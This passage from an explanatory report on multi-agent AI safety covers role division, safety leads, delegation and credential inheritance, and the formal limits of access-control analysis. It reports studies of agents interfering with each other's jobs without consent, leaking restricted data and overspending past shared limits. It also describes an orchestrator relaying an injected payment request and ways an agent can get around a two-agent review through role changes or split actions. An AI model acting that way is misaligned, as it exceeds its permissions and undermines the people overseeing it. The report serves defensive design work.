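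The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap these behaviours could account for. Across the five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on average. The analysis estimates how large that advantage would be between runs whose agents had behaved alike. It falls to 18.4 points after adjusting for whether any agent tested the program, to 16.8 after also adjusting for whether one found harm, and to 3.9 after also adjusting for whether one tried to fix it. Together, the three behaviours account for 84% of the single agents' advantage. The largest drop comes from adjusting for attempts to fix the harm, so more testing would probably not help much unless some agent also acted on the results.

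The researchers randomly assigned the set-ups but not the behaviours, so the 84% does not prove that the behaviours caused the advantage. Agents that gave patients higher priority might both attempt repairs and write more cautious rules from the start, and the analysis would then overstate the effect of the repairs. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's result, which may have influenced its findings. On the news task, the same three behaviours account for only 16% of the advantage, a share that was not statistically significant, so most of the gap there must have another cause.

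Similar passivity appears with other models and tasks. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), agents working for different researchers shared one computing budget. As the teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the proportion of agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol and from 66% to 10% with Claude Sonnet 5. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) reports that simulated social pressure weakens models' independent reasoning.

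Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes a small office simulation in which five agents with separate jobs, such as finance and engineering, recorded a customer's service outage. Each described the cause in terms of its own job and left something out, and the company's records ended up false. When decisive evidence reached all five, none corrected the records. A single agent in the same scenario kept them accurate. The author had tried several other scenarios that did not produce the failure, so this example illustrates the problem but is little evidence of how often it happens.

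### The missing comparison

A single agent differs from a nine-agent team in more than its role. It sees the whole task, can't hand off work and doesn't rely on other agents' summaries. Researchers would have to run the same nine agents twice to isolate the effect of fixed roles, once with each coder confined to one module and once with coders moving between modules. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test rotating roles. Rotation might help by showing each agent more of the program. It might also make things worse, because a coder that expects to move on has less reason to fix a module, and the next coder may assume that someone has already checked it.

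The closest comparison, in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), looks at the quality of agents' work rather than safety. Groups of agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. Some groups formed their own teams, some had instructions listing the types of team to form, and some took assignments from one agent acting as chief executive. The instructions made little difference, and the games were bad under all three setups.

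Enforcing roles more strictly has not shown a clear benefit either. Yang and colleagues tested a version of their planner, executor and reviewer team in which the software enforced the roles. The planner, for example, had to fill in a form with no space for a final answer. Between 8% and 17% of these runs never finished because they used up their allowed attempts at producing a valid message. Overall accuracy did not improve. The experiment used mathematics and science problems, where the only possible harm was a wrong answer.

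Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models because their software worked most easily with Anthropic's tools. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with GPT models, so the effect may differ in size for other developers' models.

### Which remedies worked

Having agents check each other's work did not reliably close the gap in any of the six versions that Srinivasan and colleagues tested. They tried a separate reviewer for each coder, coders reviewing one another, and review by the manager, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole program. The failures may be because reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own work, as they did in the transcripts that Shen and colleagues studied. One reviewer approved a plan that maximised misinformation even though it had written a more balanced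 algorithm itself. In Yang and colleagues' teams the reviewer made the opposite mistake and withheld approval too often, so appointing a reviewer doesn't determine how strict it will be.

Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program did not work reliably either, even though the instruction told them to fix problems in any module. Giving that responsibility to one agent worked better. In this version, the manager has to appoint one of the eight coders as safety lead. The lead must make sure that the finished program meets the safety goal, and it may change any file to do so.

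The best results came from combining the lead with a safety specification, which the manager writes before dividing the work and shares with all the coders. The table shows how many points each change added to the standard team's safety score on the sepsis task, and the gap it had to close.

| Model | Gap to close | Group chat | Safety lead | Lead and document |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | +54 | +79 | +84 |
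| Opus 4.7 | 36 | +16 | +23 | +29 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | −3 | +38 | +36 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 0 | +16 | +19 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | +6 | −1 | +11 |

The lead and document together closed the gap with four of the models and most of it with Opus 4.7. Group chat nearly closed it with Mythos Preview but didn't narrow it with Opus 4.6, so a developer would need to test group chat with their own model before relying on it. However, catching more cases on this task generally means treating more patients, and some of the teams with a lead became more cautious than the single agent.

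The lead and the document seem to work in different ways. Teams with a lead tested the program more, found more harm and fixed more of it. The document barely changed those behaviours, which account for only 6% of its benefit. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document made each coder more cautious within its own module.

On the news task, a single agent outscored the team by an average of 12.4 points. Adding the safety lead alone closed 1.5 points of this gap, the document alone closed 5.3, and the two together closed 8.5. The consulting jobs used an ethics lead in place of the safety lead. This agent was outside the normal chain of delegation and had authority over the team. With Opus 4.1, adding it was enough to raise the team's ethics score above a single agent's.

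### A safety lead and least privilege

The standard team in this experiment already violated least privilege, even without a lead who may edit any file. All the coders shared one workspace and had tools for editing files there. Appointing a lead changed one coder's role and gave it the authority to work on other modules, but it added no permission. The other coders had stayed out of each other's modules because of their instructions.

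Suppose the harness did enforce least privilege and let each coder edit only its own module. A faulty or hijacked coder could then do less damage. But a lead appointed during the run could find a fatal error in another agent's module and be unable to fix it. To allow the fix, the harness would have to widen the lead's permissions during the run, at the request of the manager, which is itself an agent. A mistake by the lead could then affect the whole program. The lead would also be judging the safety of code it had changed itself, which separation of duties is meant to prevent.

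A lead with fewer permissions might be enough. Paliskara and colleagues added a lead to teams of Claude agents that shared a computing budget. In one version, only the lead had the tools to start, stop or resize computing jobs, while in the other it could only advise. Teams with either kind of lead did better than teams without one at every team size. However, the researchers measured the value of the work completed, and it is easier to set priorities by giving advice than to repair a faulty program that way.

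The same experiment shows the danger of giving every agent wide permissions. In teams without a lead, any agent could stop or shrink another agent's job. GPT and Qwen agents did this without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Claude Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher overall, so a developer who looked only at the team's total score would have missed the problem.

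Srinivasan and colleagues tested an arrangement close to having a lead without editing tools. Coders had to report any safety concern to the manager, who could read the files and run commands but had no editing tools. This did not reliably close the gap. However, it depended on the coders noticing the harm first, whereas a lead has to look for it.

The retailer could give the refund desk a lead agent that reads every case and can put a payment on hold but cannot make or approve one. A mistaken lead could delay refunds but could not send money to the wrong person. Nobody has yet tested whether a lead that can only stop the work protects a team as well as one that can correct it.

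## How does permission pass from one agent to another, and how does it grow?

At the refund desk, refunds above $200 require two agents, and the harness gives each agent only the permissions of its current role. An agent can still cause an action its role doesn't allow. It can ask an agent that has the permission, start with a copy of another agent's credentials (the digital keys that tools check before they act), keep permissions from an earlier role, or split a forbidden action into smaller ones that the harness permits. Copied credentials and leftover permissions let a single agent do more. Asking another agent or splitting an action changes no agent's permissions, so an engineer who inspected the agents one at a time would find nothing wrong.

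### Asking an agent that has the permission

The confused deputy gets its name from an accident in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates code, which let customers choose a file for its debugging output. Staff had given the compiler permission to write to any file in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The directory also contained Tymshare's billing records. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote it.

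The operating system had correctly determined that the compiler could write to that file. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of permission, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to indicate which one it was relying on for a given file. A list of forbidden names wouldn't have solved the problem, because some users had good reason to send output to that directory and the billing file wasn't the only sensitive one in it. Hardy's remedy was for the customer to give the compiler a "capability" instead of a name. A capability both identifies a file and permits writing to it, so a customer without access to the billing file couldn't have provided one for it.

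The refund desk has a similar weakness. Suppose a customer falsely writes that a manager has already agreed to a $150 refund, and the intake agent copies this into the case file as a fact. The refund agent reads the file and pays. The harness allows the payment because it checks only that the refund agent may pay $150. The customer and the intake agent have then caused a payment that neither could have made directly.

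Language models are especially prone to this. Developers train them to do what the person prompting them asks but, as Reid and colleagues point out, generally don't train them to question whether that person is entitled to ask. A message from another agent also reaches the model as a prompt, so the model tends to treat it as an approved instruction. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that a model's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt, and that the harmful request may be a sentence in a document rather than a command. In its example, a user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one e-mail contains a request for payment. The orchestrator passes the payment request to a finance sub-agent without the task's read-only restriction. The payment tool then accepts the sub-agent's valid credentials.

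An agent can become a confused deputy without an attacker. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in simulated office workflows. In one workflow, an employee asked an assistant an ordinary planning question. The assistant could look up only public information, so it delegated the question to a specialist agent that could read full personnel, finance or security records. The employee never asked for private data but received restricted information in 70 of 90 runs. The specialist could have asked a question and received the employee's identity and permissions in the reply. Specialists asked questions in six runs, but none asked what the employee was allowed to see.

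Ma and colleagues had deliberately made this workflow vulnerable. The delegated request did not carry the employee's permissions, and the specialist's instructions encouraged it to answer fully and trust its colleagues. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often a well-designed system would leak. After they repaired the workflow to send the employee's permissions with the request, 20 new runs with one model produced no leaks.

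### Deferring to an agent with power

An agent may also check a request less carefully when it comes from someone with power over it. In another of Ma and colleagues' simulations, a company's own software change caused a 47-minute outage, and a reporter agent wrongly blamed an outside vendor. A reviewer agent could open up to two incident records before it published the official explanation. The reporter gave the same conclusion in every run, but its position in the company varied.

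| Reporter's position | Runs | Reviewer opened no relevant record | Reviewer blamed the vendor |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Vice-president who controls the reviewer's staffing and appraisal | 120 | 26 | 24 |
| Senior lawyer | 120 | 9 | 8 |
| None stated | 120 | 4 | 5 |
| Intern | 120 | 3 | 2 |

Reviewers that opened a relevant record blamed the vendor in only 2 of 438 runs. The vice-president seems to have influenced reviewers mainly by making them less likely to open those records. Even so, four of the ten models never relied on the vice-president's word to blame the vendor.

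A follow-up with 48 runs and three models tested the reporter's title and its power over the reviewer separately. Power raised the error rate by 25 percentage points, but the title of vice-president alone did not. This would suggest that an agent can't gain deference just by claiming a senior title, but the follow-up was too small to be conclusive (p = 0.07 for the effect of power).

The reviewers in this simulation were explaining an outage rather than approving a payment, so the result is only indirect evidence about permissions. A reviewer at the refund desk could face similar pressure if a proposal came from the orchestrator, which can take away the reviewer's role.

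### Starting a helper with its parent's credentials

The refund agent's helper needs to read the courier's delivery records, and the harness described earlier grants it that permission for an hour. A simpler harness would start the helper with a copy of the refund agent's credentials. The helper could then pay refunds of up to $200, although its role is only to look up a delivery. A misleading entry in the courier's records might lead it to make a payment, whereas a helper that could only read would at worst return a wrong answer.

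Some coding agents do pass on their permissions in full. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, listed 599 outcomes that an owner might want to control, such as deleting a file outside the project. They used source code and experiments to work out which agents and people could bring about each outcome in OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode. They call this "authority", which corresponds to what this report calls permission.

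An agent scores 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, 1/2 if one other participant has to take part, 1/3 if two others do, and 0 if it can't contribute. The score for agent *p* is the average over all 599 outcomes:

a(*p*) = (1/599) × Σ 1/d(*p*, *x*)

Here d(*p*, *x*) is the size of the smallest group that includes *p*, can bring about outcome *x*, and needs every one of its members to do so. In the Codex mode that asks the user for approval, the main agent can bring about 318 outcomes alone and 279 together with the user. Its score is (318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764. The agents it starts inherit its settings, so each also scores 0.764. In full-access mode, the main agent and the agents it starts all score 1.

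OpenCode's Explore helper is meant to search code, but it scored 0.896, the same as the main agent, because it could also run commands on the computer. Gemini CLI's Investigator helper could only read, and it scored 0.115, while the main agent scored up to 0.916. Whether a helper inherits the main agent's permissions is therefore a design choice, and the helper's role is a poor guide to which permissions it has.

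Another example is OpenCode's planning mode, in which the main agent lacks the ordinary editing tool but can run commands that change files and can delegate to agents that have the tool. Chen and colleagues found that the planning and building modes allowed the same 537 outcomes. Reid and colleagues treat this kind of delegation, in which an agent launches a helper with a permission it lacks, as a variant of the confused deputy.

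A helper with full permissions is another agent that can act alone, so adding one doesn't create a check. Adding a required reviewer, like the one at the refund desk, lowers an agent's score on Chen and colleagues' measure, but a Codex agent's score stays the same no matter how many helpers it starts.

### What common frameworks do by default

Many developers build agent teams with a framework, a code library for running agents and passing work between them. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) examines the default settings of three frameworks and of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. Dantuluri and Sundi assumed that an attacker fully controlled one agent's model and asked whether the defaults would confine that agent to its own task.

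| System | How Dantuluri and Sundi examined it | Built-in limits on delegated permission |
| :- | :- | :- |
| LangGraph | Ran it with a scripted agent | None |
| CrewAI | Inspected the code | None |
| AutoGen | Inspected the code | None |
| Model Context Protocol | Read the specification | Partial |

The protocol ties each credential to one server and supports short-lived credentials. But it does not require an agent to narrow its permissions when it delegates to another agent, or to record the chain of delegation. The three frameworks are not presented as permission controls, and developers can add their own limits, so the results describe what a developer gets without adding any. Dantuluri and Sundi ran only LangGraph and based the other entries on their reading of code and documents. They report that Mellafe Zuvic reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph in a separate audit.

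They also simulated 2,000 random delegations in an invented environment with 8,100 possible actions. When all agents shared the same credentials, a compromised sub-agent could take all 8,100 actions. When a program outside the model gave each sub-agent narrower credentials for its own task, a compromised sub-agent could take an average of 1.5.

The size of this difference follows from the set-up, since the researchers chose the number of actions in the environment and the size of the tasks. More generally, the damage possible with shared credentials grows with every tool a company connects, while with narrowed credentials it depends on the task. The simulation used no language model, so it can't show how often an agent would misuse its access, or how often narrow credentials would stop one from finishing legitimate work. Dantuluri and Sundi have a commercial interest in the result, because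 their company, VotalAI, sells a product that controls what agents can access.

Experiments with simulated tools suggest that agents use surplus permissions when they have them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) reports that many mainstream models choose a more powerful tool when a less powerful one would do, including after a temporary failure. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models and told the agents how much privilege each tool carried. This cut unnecessary use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, or half. On most models, however, the main effect was that agents tried standard tools before turning to powerful ones. A helper at the refund desk whose delivery lookup fails might try whatever else its parent's credentials allow.

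### Keeping permissions from an earlier role

Suppose the orchestrator turns a refund agent into a reviewer, and the harness adds the reviewer's permissions without removing the old ones. If P(*r*) is the set of permissions that belong to role *r*, an agent that has held roles *r*₁ to *r*ₖ has

P(*r*₁) ∪ P(*r*₂) ∪ … ∪ P(*r*ₖ)

The agent's set of permissions can grow with each new role and never shrinks. At 9:50 the agent is working as a refund agent and proposes a refund of $540. At 10:00 it becomes a reviewer, and at 10:05 it takes the same case from the queue and approves it. The harness has a proposal and an approval, so it releases the money. The retailer's policy requires two agents for this decision, but one agent made it alone. Because that agent kept its old permissions, it can continue to propose refunds and approve them.

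Removing the old permissions at 10:00 would keep the agent from holding both sets at once, but it would not stop the $540 payment, because the agent had permission to propose when it proposed and to approve when it approved. A dynamic separation-of-duties rule, which stops an agent from having both roles active in one session, would also let the payment through if each role change started a new session. To stop the payment, the harness would have to check who made the proposal before accepting the approval.

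An agent might get its own proposal approved without changing role. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) traces separation of duties to accounting and quotes an industry analysis of why it may fail for agents: people can't approve their own requests, but "Agents can, by routing through each other." A refund agent that can start a sub-agent in the reviewer role can also write the prompt that tells the sub-agent how to review. The harness would record two agents, although one had written the other's instructions.

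Permissions granted for a single task can outlast it in the same way. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a coding agent adding a timeout setting to a program. The agent starts with access to one source file and its test. When the work extends to a second file, the harness grants access to that file too, and should withdraw it when that part of the work ends. If it doesn't, the agent can still use the second file during later, unrelated work.

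Long-running agents have more chances to accumulate permissions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, notes that agents which handle one task at a time avoid this problem only because their permissions reset between tasks. A persistent agent can keep a permission long after the consent behind it has lapsed, and usually no mechanism detects this. Only 72 of the 435 works in the survey dealt with authority. Nobody seems to have measured how often role changes leave old permissions behind in working teams, so the evidence for this concern is limited to reasoning and worked examples.

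### Adding up permitted actions

A customer returns three damaged lamps that cost $180 each. If one refund agent handles the whole claim, it has to propose a $540 refund and wait for a reviewer. If the orchestrator assigns each lamp's refund to a different agent, all three can pay immediately because each payment is below $200. The customer receives $540 without a review, although no agent has exceeded its permissions or gained new ones.

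*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines the problem generally as an agent taking a series of actions that are each authorised but whose combined effect goes beyond what its principal intended. Access controls that judge each action separately cannot detect this. The definition concerns a single agent, but the problem is harder to notice with several agents because each may know only about its own actions.

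Ma and colleagues tested a shared spending limit in a simulation where one customer contacted five service agents over twelve days. The agents had separate roles, such as support, billing and customer retention. Each could pay the customer once, up to $20, without approval. The staff handbook limited their combined payments to $40 per customer per quarter, but no software enforced this limit. In 47 of 60 runs, payments that were each within the $20 limit added up to more than $40. This happened with all ten models.

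Many of the agents could see the payment history. In one run, the customer had already received $40 when the billing agent read the total and paid another $10. The service recovery agent then read the new total of $50 and paid $15. In 33 of the 48 runs that went over the limit by any means, the agent that crossed it had the previous total in its context. But it had searched the company's policy in only 6 runs, and it explicitly acknowledged the limit in only one. Sharing the payment history would probably not have kept payments within the limit unless the agents also looked up the rule or software enforced it.

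The simulation encouraged overspending, so the 78% failure rate is not an estimate for real companies. The researchers told the simulated customer to ask several agents for money and to hide earlier payments. The agents were judged on how long they took, and checking the payment history took time. Larger payments could also raise their satisfaction scores. Under stronger performance pressure, failures rose from 21 in 30 runs to 26 in 30. After a repair to the workflow, the total stayed within $40 in all 20 new runs, which used one model.

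The agents' roles never changed in this simulation, so permitted actions can add up to a forbidden one even when roles are fixed. Assigning roles at runtime makes the total harder to limit, because a per-agent cap allows a larger total each time another agent gets the role. If every refund agent may pay out $2,000 a day, a desk with two of them can pay out $4,000. When the orchestrator gives two intake agents the refund role to clear a queue, the desk's daily maximum doubles to $8,000 even though the cap on each agent is the same.

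## Can anyone tell in advance which permissions an agent may end up with?

An engineer can often work out every permission that each agent in a particular system could ever obtain. This is possible if the rules for passing permissions on are simple enough or the number of agents is limited. But computer scientists proved in 1976 that no method can do this for every system. Assigning roles and permissions at runtime makes the task harder because it creates many more situations to check and often lets agents start new agents.

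### Counting the possibilities at a small desk

Suppose a refund desk has three agents and a day divided into three phases. At the start of each phase, the orchestrator gives each agent the intake, refund or reviewer role, and more than one agent can have the same role. A fixed-role design has one assignment, which lasts all day. Runtime assignment allows 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible assignments in each phase, and 27³ = 19,683 possible sequences over the day.

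Many of these sequences give one agent both the refund role and the reviewer role at some point. A single agent has 3³ = 27 possible role histories. Eight of them (2³) never include the refund role, eight never include the reviewer role, and one, intake all day, includes neither. The number that include both is therefore

27 − 8 − 8 + 1 = 12

The other 15 histories are free of the conflict. A sequence is free of it only if all three agents have one of those 15 histories, which is true of 15³ = 3,375 sequences. In the remaining 16,308 (83%), at least one agent holds both the payment and the approval role during the day. Requiring exactly one agent in each role cuts the number of sequences to 216, but 174 of those (81%) still contain the conflict.

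Only some of these sequences would allow the $540 refund described earlier, which one agent proposed and then approved after changing role. An agent can do this only if it has the refund role first and the reviewer role later, which happens in seven of its 27 possible histories. In 20³ = 8,000 sequences, no agent has such a history. In the other 11,683 (59%), at least one does, so the abuse is possible. The 59% is a share of the possible sequences, not a probability, because an orchestrator doesn't pick roles at random.

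A computer can list 19,683 sequences almost instantly. With ten agents and eight phases there are 3⁸⁰, or about 1.5 × 10³⁸, and no computer could list them all. But a program can find out whether an agent could have held both roles without listing the sequences. It only needs to track the set of roles the agent has held so far, and three roles make only eight possible sets. This shortcut works because the roles come from a short, fixed list. The right method is less obvious when agents can create other agents and pass permissions among themselves.

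### The access matrix

Computer scientists usually study that problem with an access matrix, a table with a row for each subject (a person or program that acts) and a column for each object it might act on. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) traces the idea to Dennis and Van Horn and to Lampson. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. The original refund desk looks like this:

| | Orders | Case files | Payment tool |
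| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Intake agent | read | write | none |
| Refund agent | none | read | pay, propose |
| Reviewer agent | read | read | approve |

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, added rules for changing the matrix. In their model, a system has finite lists of rights and commands. A command first checks whether certain rights are present in certain cells. If they all are, it carries out a short series of operations, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or an object. Subjects also have columns, because one subject can have rights over another.

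A command for starting a helper agent could read:

```
command START_HELPER(parent, helper, file)
  if read in (parent, file)
  then
    create subject helper
    enter read into (helper, file)
end
```

Any agent that can read a file can run this command. It adds a row and a column for the helper and enters "read" in the helper's cell for that file. Nothing limits how often agents can run it, and the helpers can run it too.

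The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given matrix, can put a given right into a cell that did not contain it before. Harrison and colleagues call this a leak. A leak need not be harmful, and START_HELPER leaks the right to read every time it runs. To get a useful answer, they suggest first removing the subjects that the owner trusts. An engineer at the retailer could give anyone the right to pay, so the answer is trivially "yes" if the engineer is in the matrix. The retailer wants to know whether the agents could spread that right without the engineer.

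Tripunitara and Li point out in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* that the word "before" is ambiguous. In the 1976 definition, it means just before the operation that enters the right. Tripunitara and Li think it more natural to compare with the starting matrix, so that a subject losing a right and later regaining it doesn't count as a leak. They show that under either meaning, no algorithm can decide for every system whether a right can leak.

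Which version of the definition is better for agents that change roles depends on the rule. When a refund agent becomes a reviewer and then a refund agent again, it regains the right to pay. The 1976 definition counts this as a leak, although nothing is wrong. But suppose the harness gives each reviewer the right to approve a particular case, and deletes that right if the agent proposes a payment on the case. If a later role change restores the right, the agent can approve its own proposal. The 1976 definition counts this as a leak too, but a comparison with the starting matrix does not if the agent had the right at the start.

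### Why no method works for every system

The proof uses a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head positioned at one cell. At any time, the machine is in one of a finite number of states. At each step, it reads the symbol under the head, and a fixed table determines which symbol it writes there, whether the head moves left or right, and which state comes next. A classic result is that no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state.

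Harrison and colleagues showed how to build a permission system that imitates any Turing machine.

| In the Turing machine | In the access matrix |
| :- | :- |
| A cell of the tape | A subject |
| The order of the cells | Each subject has the right "own" over the next |
| A cell contains the symbol X | That subject has the right X over itself |
| The head is at a cell, and the machine is in state q | That subject has the right q over itself |
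| The last cell used so far | That subject has the right "end" over itself |

Every entry in the machine's table becomes a command. Suppose the machine, in state q and reading X, writes Y, moves left and enters state p. The matching command checks that one subject owns another and that the second has the rights q and X over itself. It deletes those two rights, then gives the second subject the right Y over itself and the first subject the right p over itself. When the head moves right beyond the last cell used so far, the command creates a new subject to serve as the next cell.

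At most one command can apply at any time, so the matrix changes in step with the machine. The right that stands for the final state appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that answered the safety question for every system could therefore decide which Turing machines reach their final states, and no algorithm can do that. Tripunitara and Li found a small gap in the proof for machines that begin in their final state and closed it by treating those machines separately.

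Harrison and colleagues also proved a stronger result: for one fixed list of commands, no algorithm can answer the question for every starting matrix. Even a method designed for one specific system can therefore fail. In their proof, the commands imitate a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine.

The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from analysing a particular case, and some cases are easy. Tripunitara and Li describe a small system in which a user called Alice owns a file. The only command that grants the right to read requires the user who runs it to have that right already. Nobody has it at the start, so nobody can ever get it.

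### Systems that can be analysed

If no command can create a subject or an object, the number of possible matrices is finite. With *g* rights, *s* subjects and *o* objects, each of the *s* × *o* cells can contain any subset of the rights, so there are at most

2^(*g* × *s* × *o*)

matrices. A program could in principle explore them all, but with 5 rights, 10 agents and 20 objects the limit is 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Harrison and colleagues proved that this case is complete for polynomial space. That means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only moderately with the problem's size. All known methods for such problems can take exponential time. Every real computer has some limit on how many objects it can create, so the question is always decidable in practice, but the limit alone doesn't make it easy.

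Harrison and colleagues could also decide whether a system can leak when each command performs only one operation, so that no command can both create a helper and grant a right. A new helper then starts with no rights, and commands can recognise a subject only by the rights in its row and column. Any leak that uses many new subjects can therefore be produced with just one, which limits the length of the shortest leaking sequence. For any fixed list of commands, the time needed is polynomial in the size of the starting matrix. If the list of commands is part of the problem, the question is NP-complete, so it almost certainly takes exponential time in the worst case.

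Tripunitara and Li found an error in this proof too. It ignored commands that delete rights, but sometimes a right can leak only if a subject first loses it and then regains it. Their corrected proof allows somewhat longer sequences, and the result still holds. But the result has little practical use. Harrison and colleagues considered single-operation systems too restricted to be interesting, and START_HELPER falls outside the class because it both creates a helper and gives it a right.

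Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, introduced a more useful case, the take-grant model. It allows unlimited creation but fixes the rules by which rights spread. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives four of them:

- Take: a subject with the right "take" over another subject or object can copy any right the other has.
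- Grant: a subject with the right "grant" over another can give it any right that the subject has itself.
- Create: a subject can create a new subject or object and have any rights over it.
- Remove: a subject can give up rights that it has.

When all the participants are subjects, one of them can obtain a right if and only if another already has it and a chain of "take" or "grant" links connects the two. A program can check this in time proportional to the size of the network. Chains that pass through passive objects, such as files, need more detailed conditions, but the check is just as fast.

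The links can point in either direction, which is easy to overlook. Suppose an orchestrator can grant rights to a refund agent but can't take any from it, and only the refund agent has the right to pay. An engineer might conclude that rights flow only downwards. Four steps, adapted from an example of Snyder's, move the right to pay up to the orchestrator:

1. The orchestrator creates a folder, with the rights "take" and "grant" over it.
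2. It gives the refund agent the right "grant" over the folder.
3. The refund agent uses that right to put its right to pay in the folder. In a real system this might mean saving a credential there.
4. The orchestrator takes the right to pay from the folder.

The refund agent has to cooperate in this. Snyder also analysed theft, in which a subject obtains a right although none of its original holders grants it. A subject can steal a right only if it can get the "take" right over a holder. The holder may still take part in other ways, for example by being deceived into granting access to something else. Snyder showed how to calculate the smallest number of subjects that must act for a right to spread. Chen and colleagues' scores for coding agents use a similar count of the participants an outcome requires.

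The take-grant rules contain no condition such as "unless this agent made the proposal", so they can't directly express the retailer's two-agent rule. Other models allow more varied rules by giving each subject a type and restricting which types can create which. The main restriction is that a chain of creation can't lead from one type through others back to the first, although a type may create more of its own. At the refund desk, refund agents could start look-up helpers, which could start more look-up helpers but not refund agents.

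### Role changes and the steps of a job

Role changes are easier to analyse than permissions in general if the harness attaches permissions to a fixed list of roles. The engineer can analyse one agent at a time if each rule for changing an agent's role depends only on the roles that agent has held. One such rule is "an agent may become a reviewer if it has never been a refund agent". With *r* roles, there are 2^*r* sets of roles to consider. Starting more agents adds no new cases, as long as each begins with one of these sets.

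The 24 roles in the earlier example of role explosion can be combined into about 16.8 million sets, which a computer can search easily. Each additional role doubles that number. If a rule depends on other agents, such as "only if somebody else is reviewing", the engineer has to analyse those agents together.

Under separation of duties, a job also needs enough different agents to complete it. Suppose agents A and B can both propose a large refund, but only A can approve one. If the orchestrator assigns the proposal to A, this breaks no rule yet, but no agent is left to approve the refund. Assigning the proposal to B leaves A free to approve it. A harness can prevent this problem by checking, before it accepts an assignment, that eligible agents remain for all later steps.

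This check is hard in the worst case. We can draw each step as a dot and join two dots with a line if different agents must do those steps. If there are three agents and each can do any step, assigning the work is the same as colouring the dots with three colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

Most jobs have few steps, though, and then the number of agents hardly matters. In a job with *k* steps, the program can set aside every step that has at least *k* eligible agents, because at least one of them will be free no matter who does the other steps. Each remaining step has at most *k* − 1 candidates, so there are at most (*k* − 1)^*k* combinations to try. For five steps, the limit is 1,024 combinations, however many agents the retailer runs.

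A role change can invalidate the check's result. If B has made the proposal and the orchestrator then moves A to intake, the case cannot proceed. Making B the reviewer would let it proceed, but B would then approve its own proposal. The harness therefore has to record who did what and repeat the check whenever roles change.

*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proves that some such memory is necessary. Suppose an agent may do either *a* or *b*, but not *a* followed by *b*. A control that only checks the current action against a fixed list of permitted actions must treat *b* the same way whether or not *a* came first. It therefore either allows the forbidden sequence or blocks *b* even when it would be harmless. At the refund desk, *a* is an agent's proposal and *b* is the same agent's approval. The fixed-role desk needs no such memory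 because no agent there can do both.

### From computer accounts to AI agents

Starting a sub-agent resembles the creation step in the 1976 proof. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) cites the same theorem when discussing agents that obtain new resources from outside providers as they work. Some agent teams may still be possible to analyse, because the proof relies on commands designed to imitate a computer, and a developer can choose much simpler ones.

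One choice is to cap the number of agents and objects. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) includes a type of delegation that limits the length of the chain, but this doesn't cap the total, since one parent could still start any number of helpers. Another choice is to require that no helper receive more permissions than its parent had, as *DelegateGuard* (2026) does.

*FAVA* (2026) checks requests against a finite graph of permissions and data flows. A solver either returns a set of permissions that satisfies the policy or produces a counterexample. The guarantee covers only what is in the graph. An engineer who left the commands that OpenCode's planning mode can run out of the graph would wrongly conclude that the mode can't edit files.

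Rules that involve counting can make the question undecidable again, even if no agent creates another. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) considers policies with two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. No algorithm can tell, for every such policy, whether some sequence of actions would break it. An algorithm does exist, and needs only polynomial memory, for a restricted class in which a rule may compare a counter with a fixed number but not with another counter. A cap of $40 per customer seems to belong to this class, because the total only rises and the limit is constant.

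Enforcement can still work where prediction fails. The same paper shows how to build a check that blocks forbidden sequences as they occur, for policies of a suitable form. The retailer might be unable to tell whether its agents could ever reach a forbidden state, but still have a harness that stops them at the last step.

Even when an analysis succeeds, it shows what agents could do and doesn't predict what a language model will choose. In model checking, a program explores the states a system can reach and looks for one that breaks a rule. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes versions for agents in which the states include the task, the memory and the history of tool calls. One of these, AgentVerify, treats the language model as a source of unpredictable choices within a finite set of states, according to *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026).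 The check therefore has to cover every choice the model could make, including ones it would almost never make.

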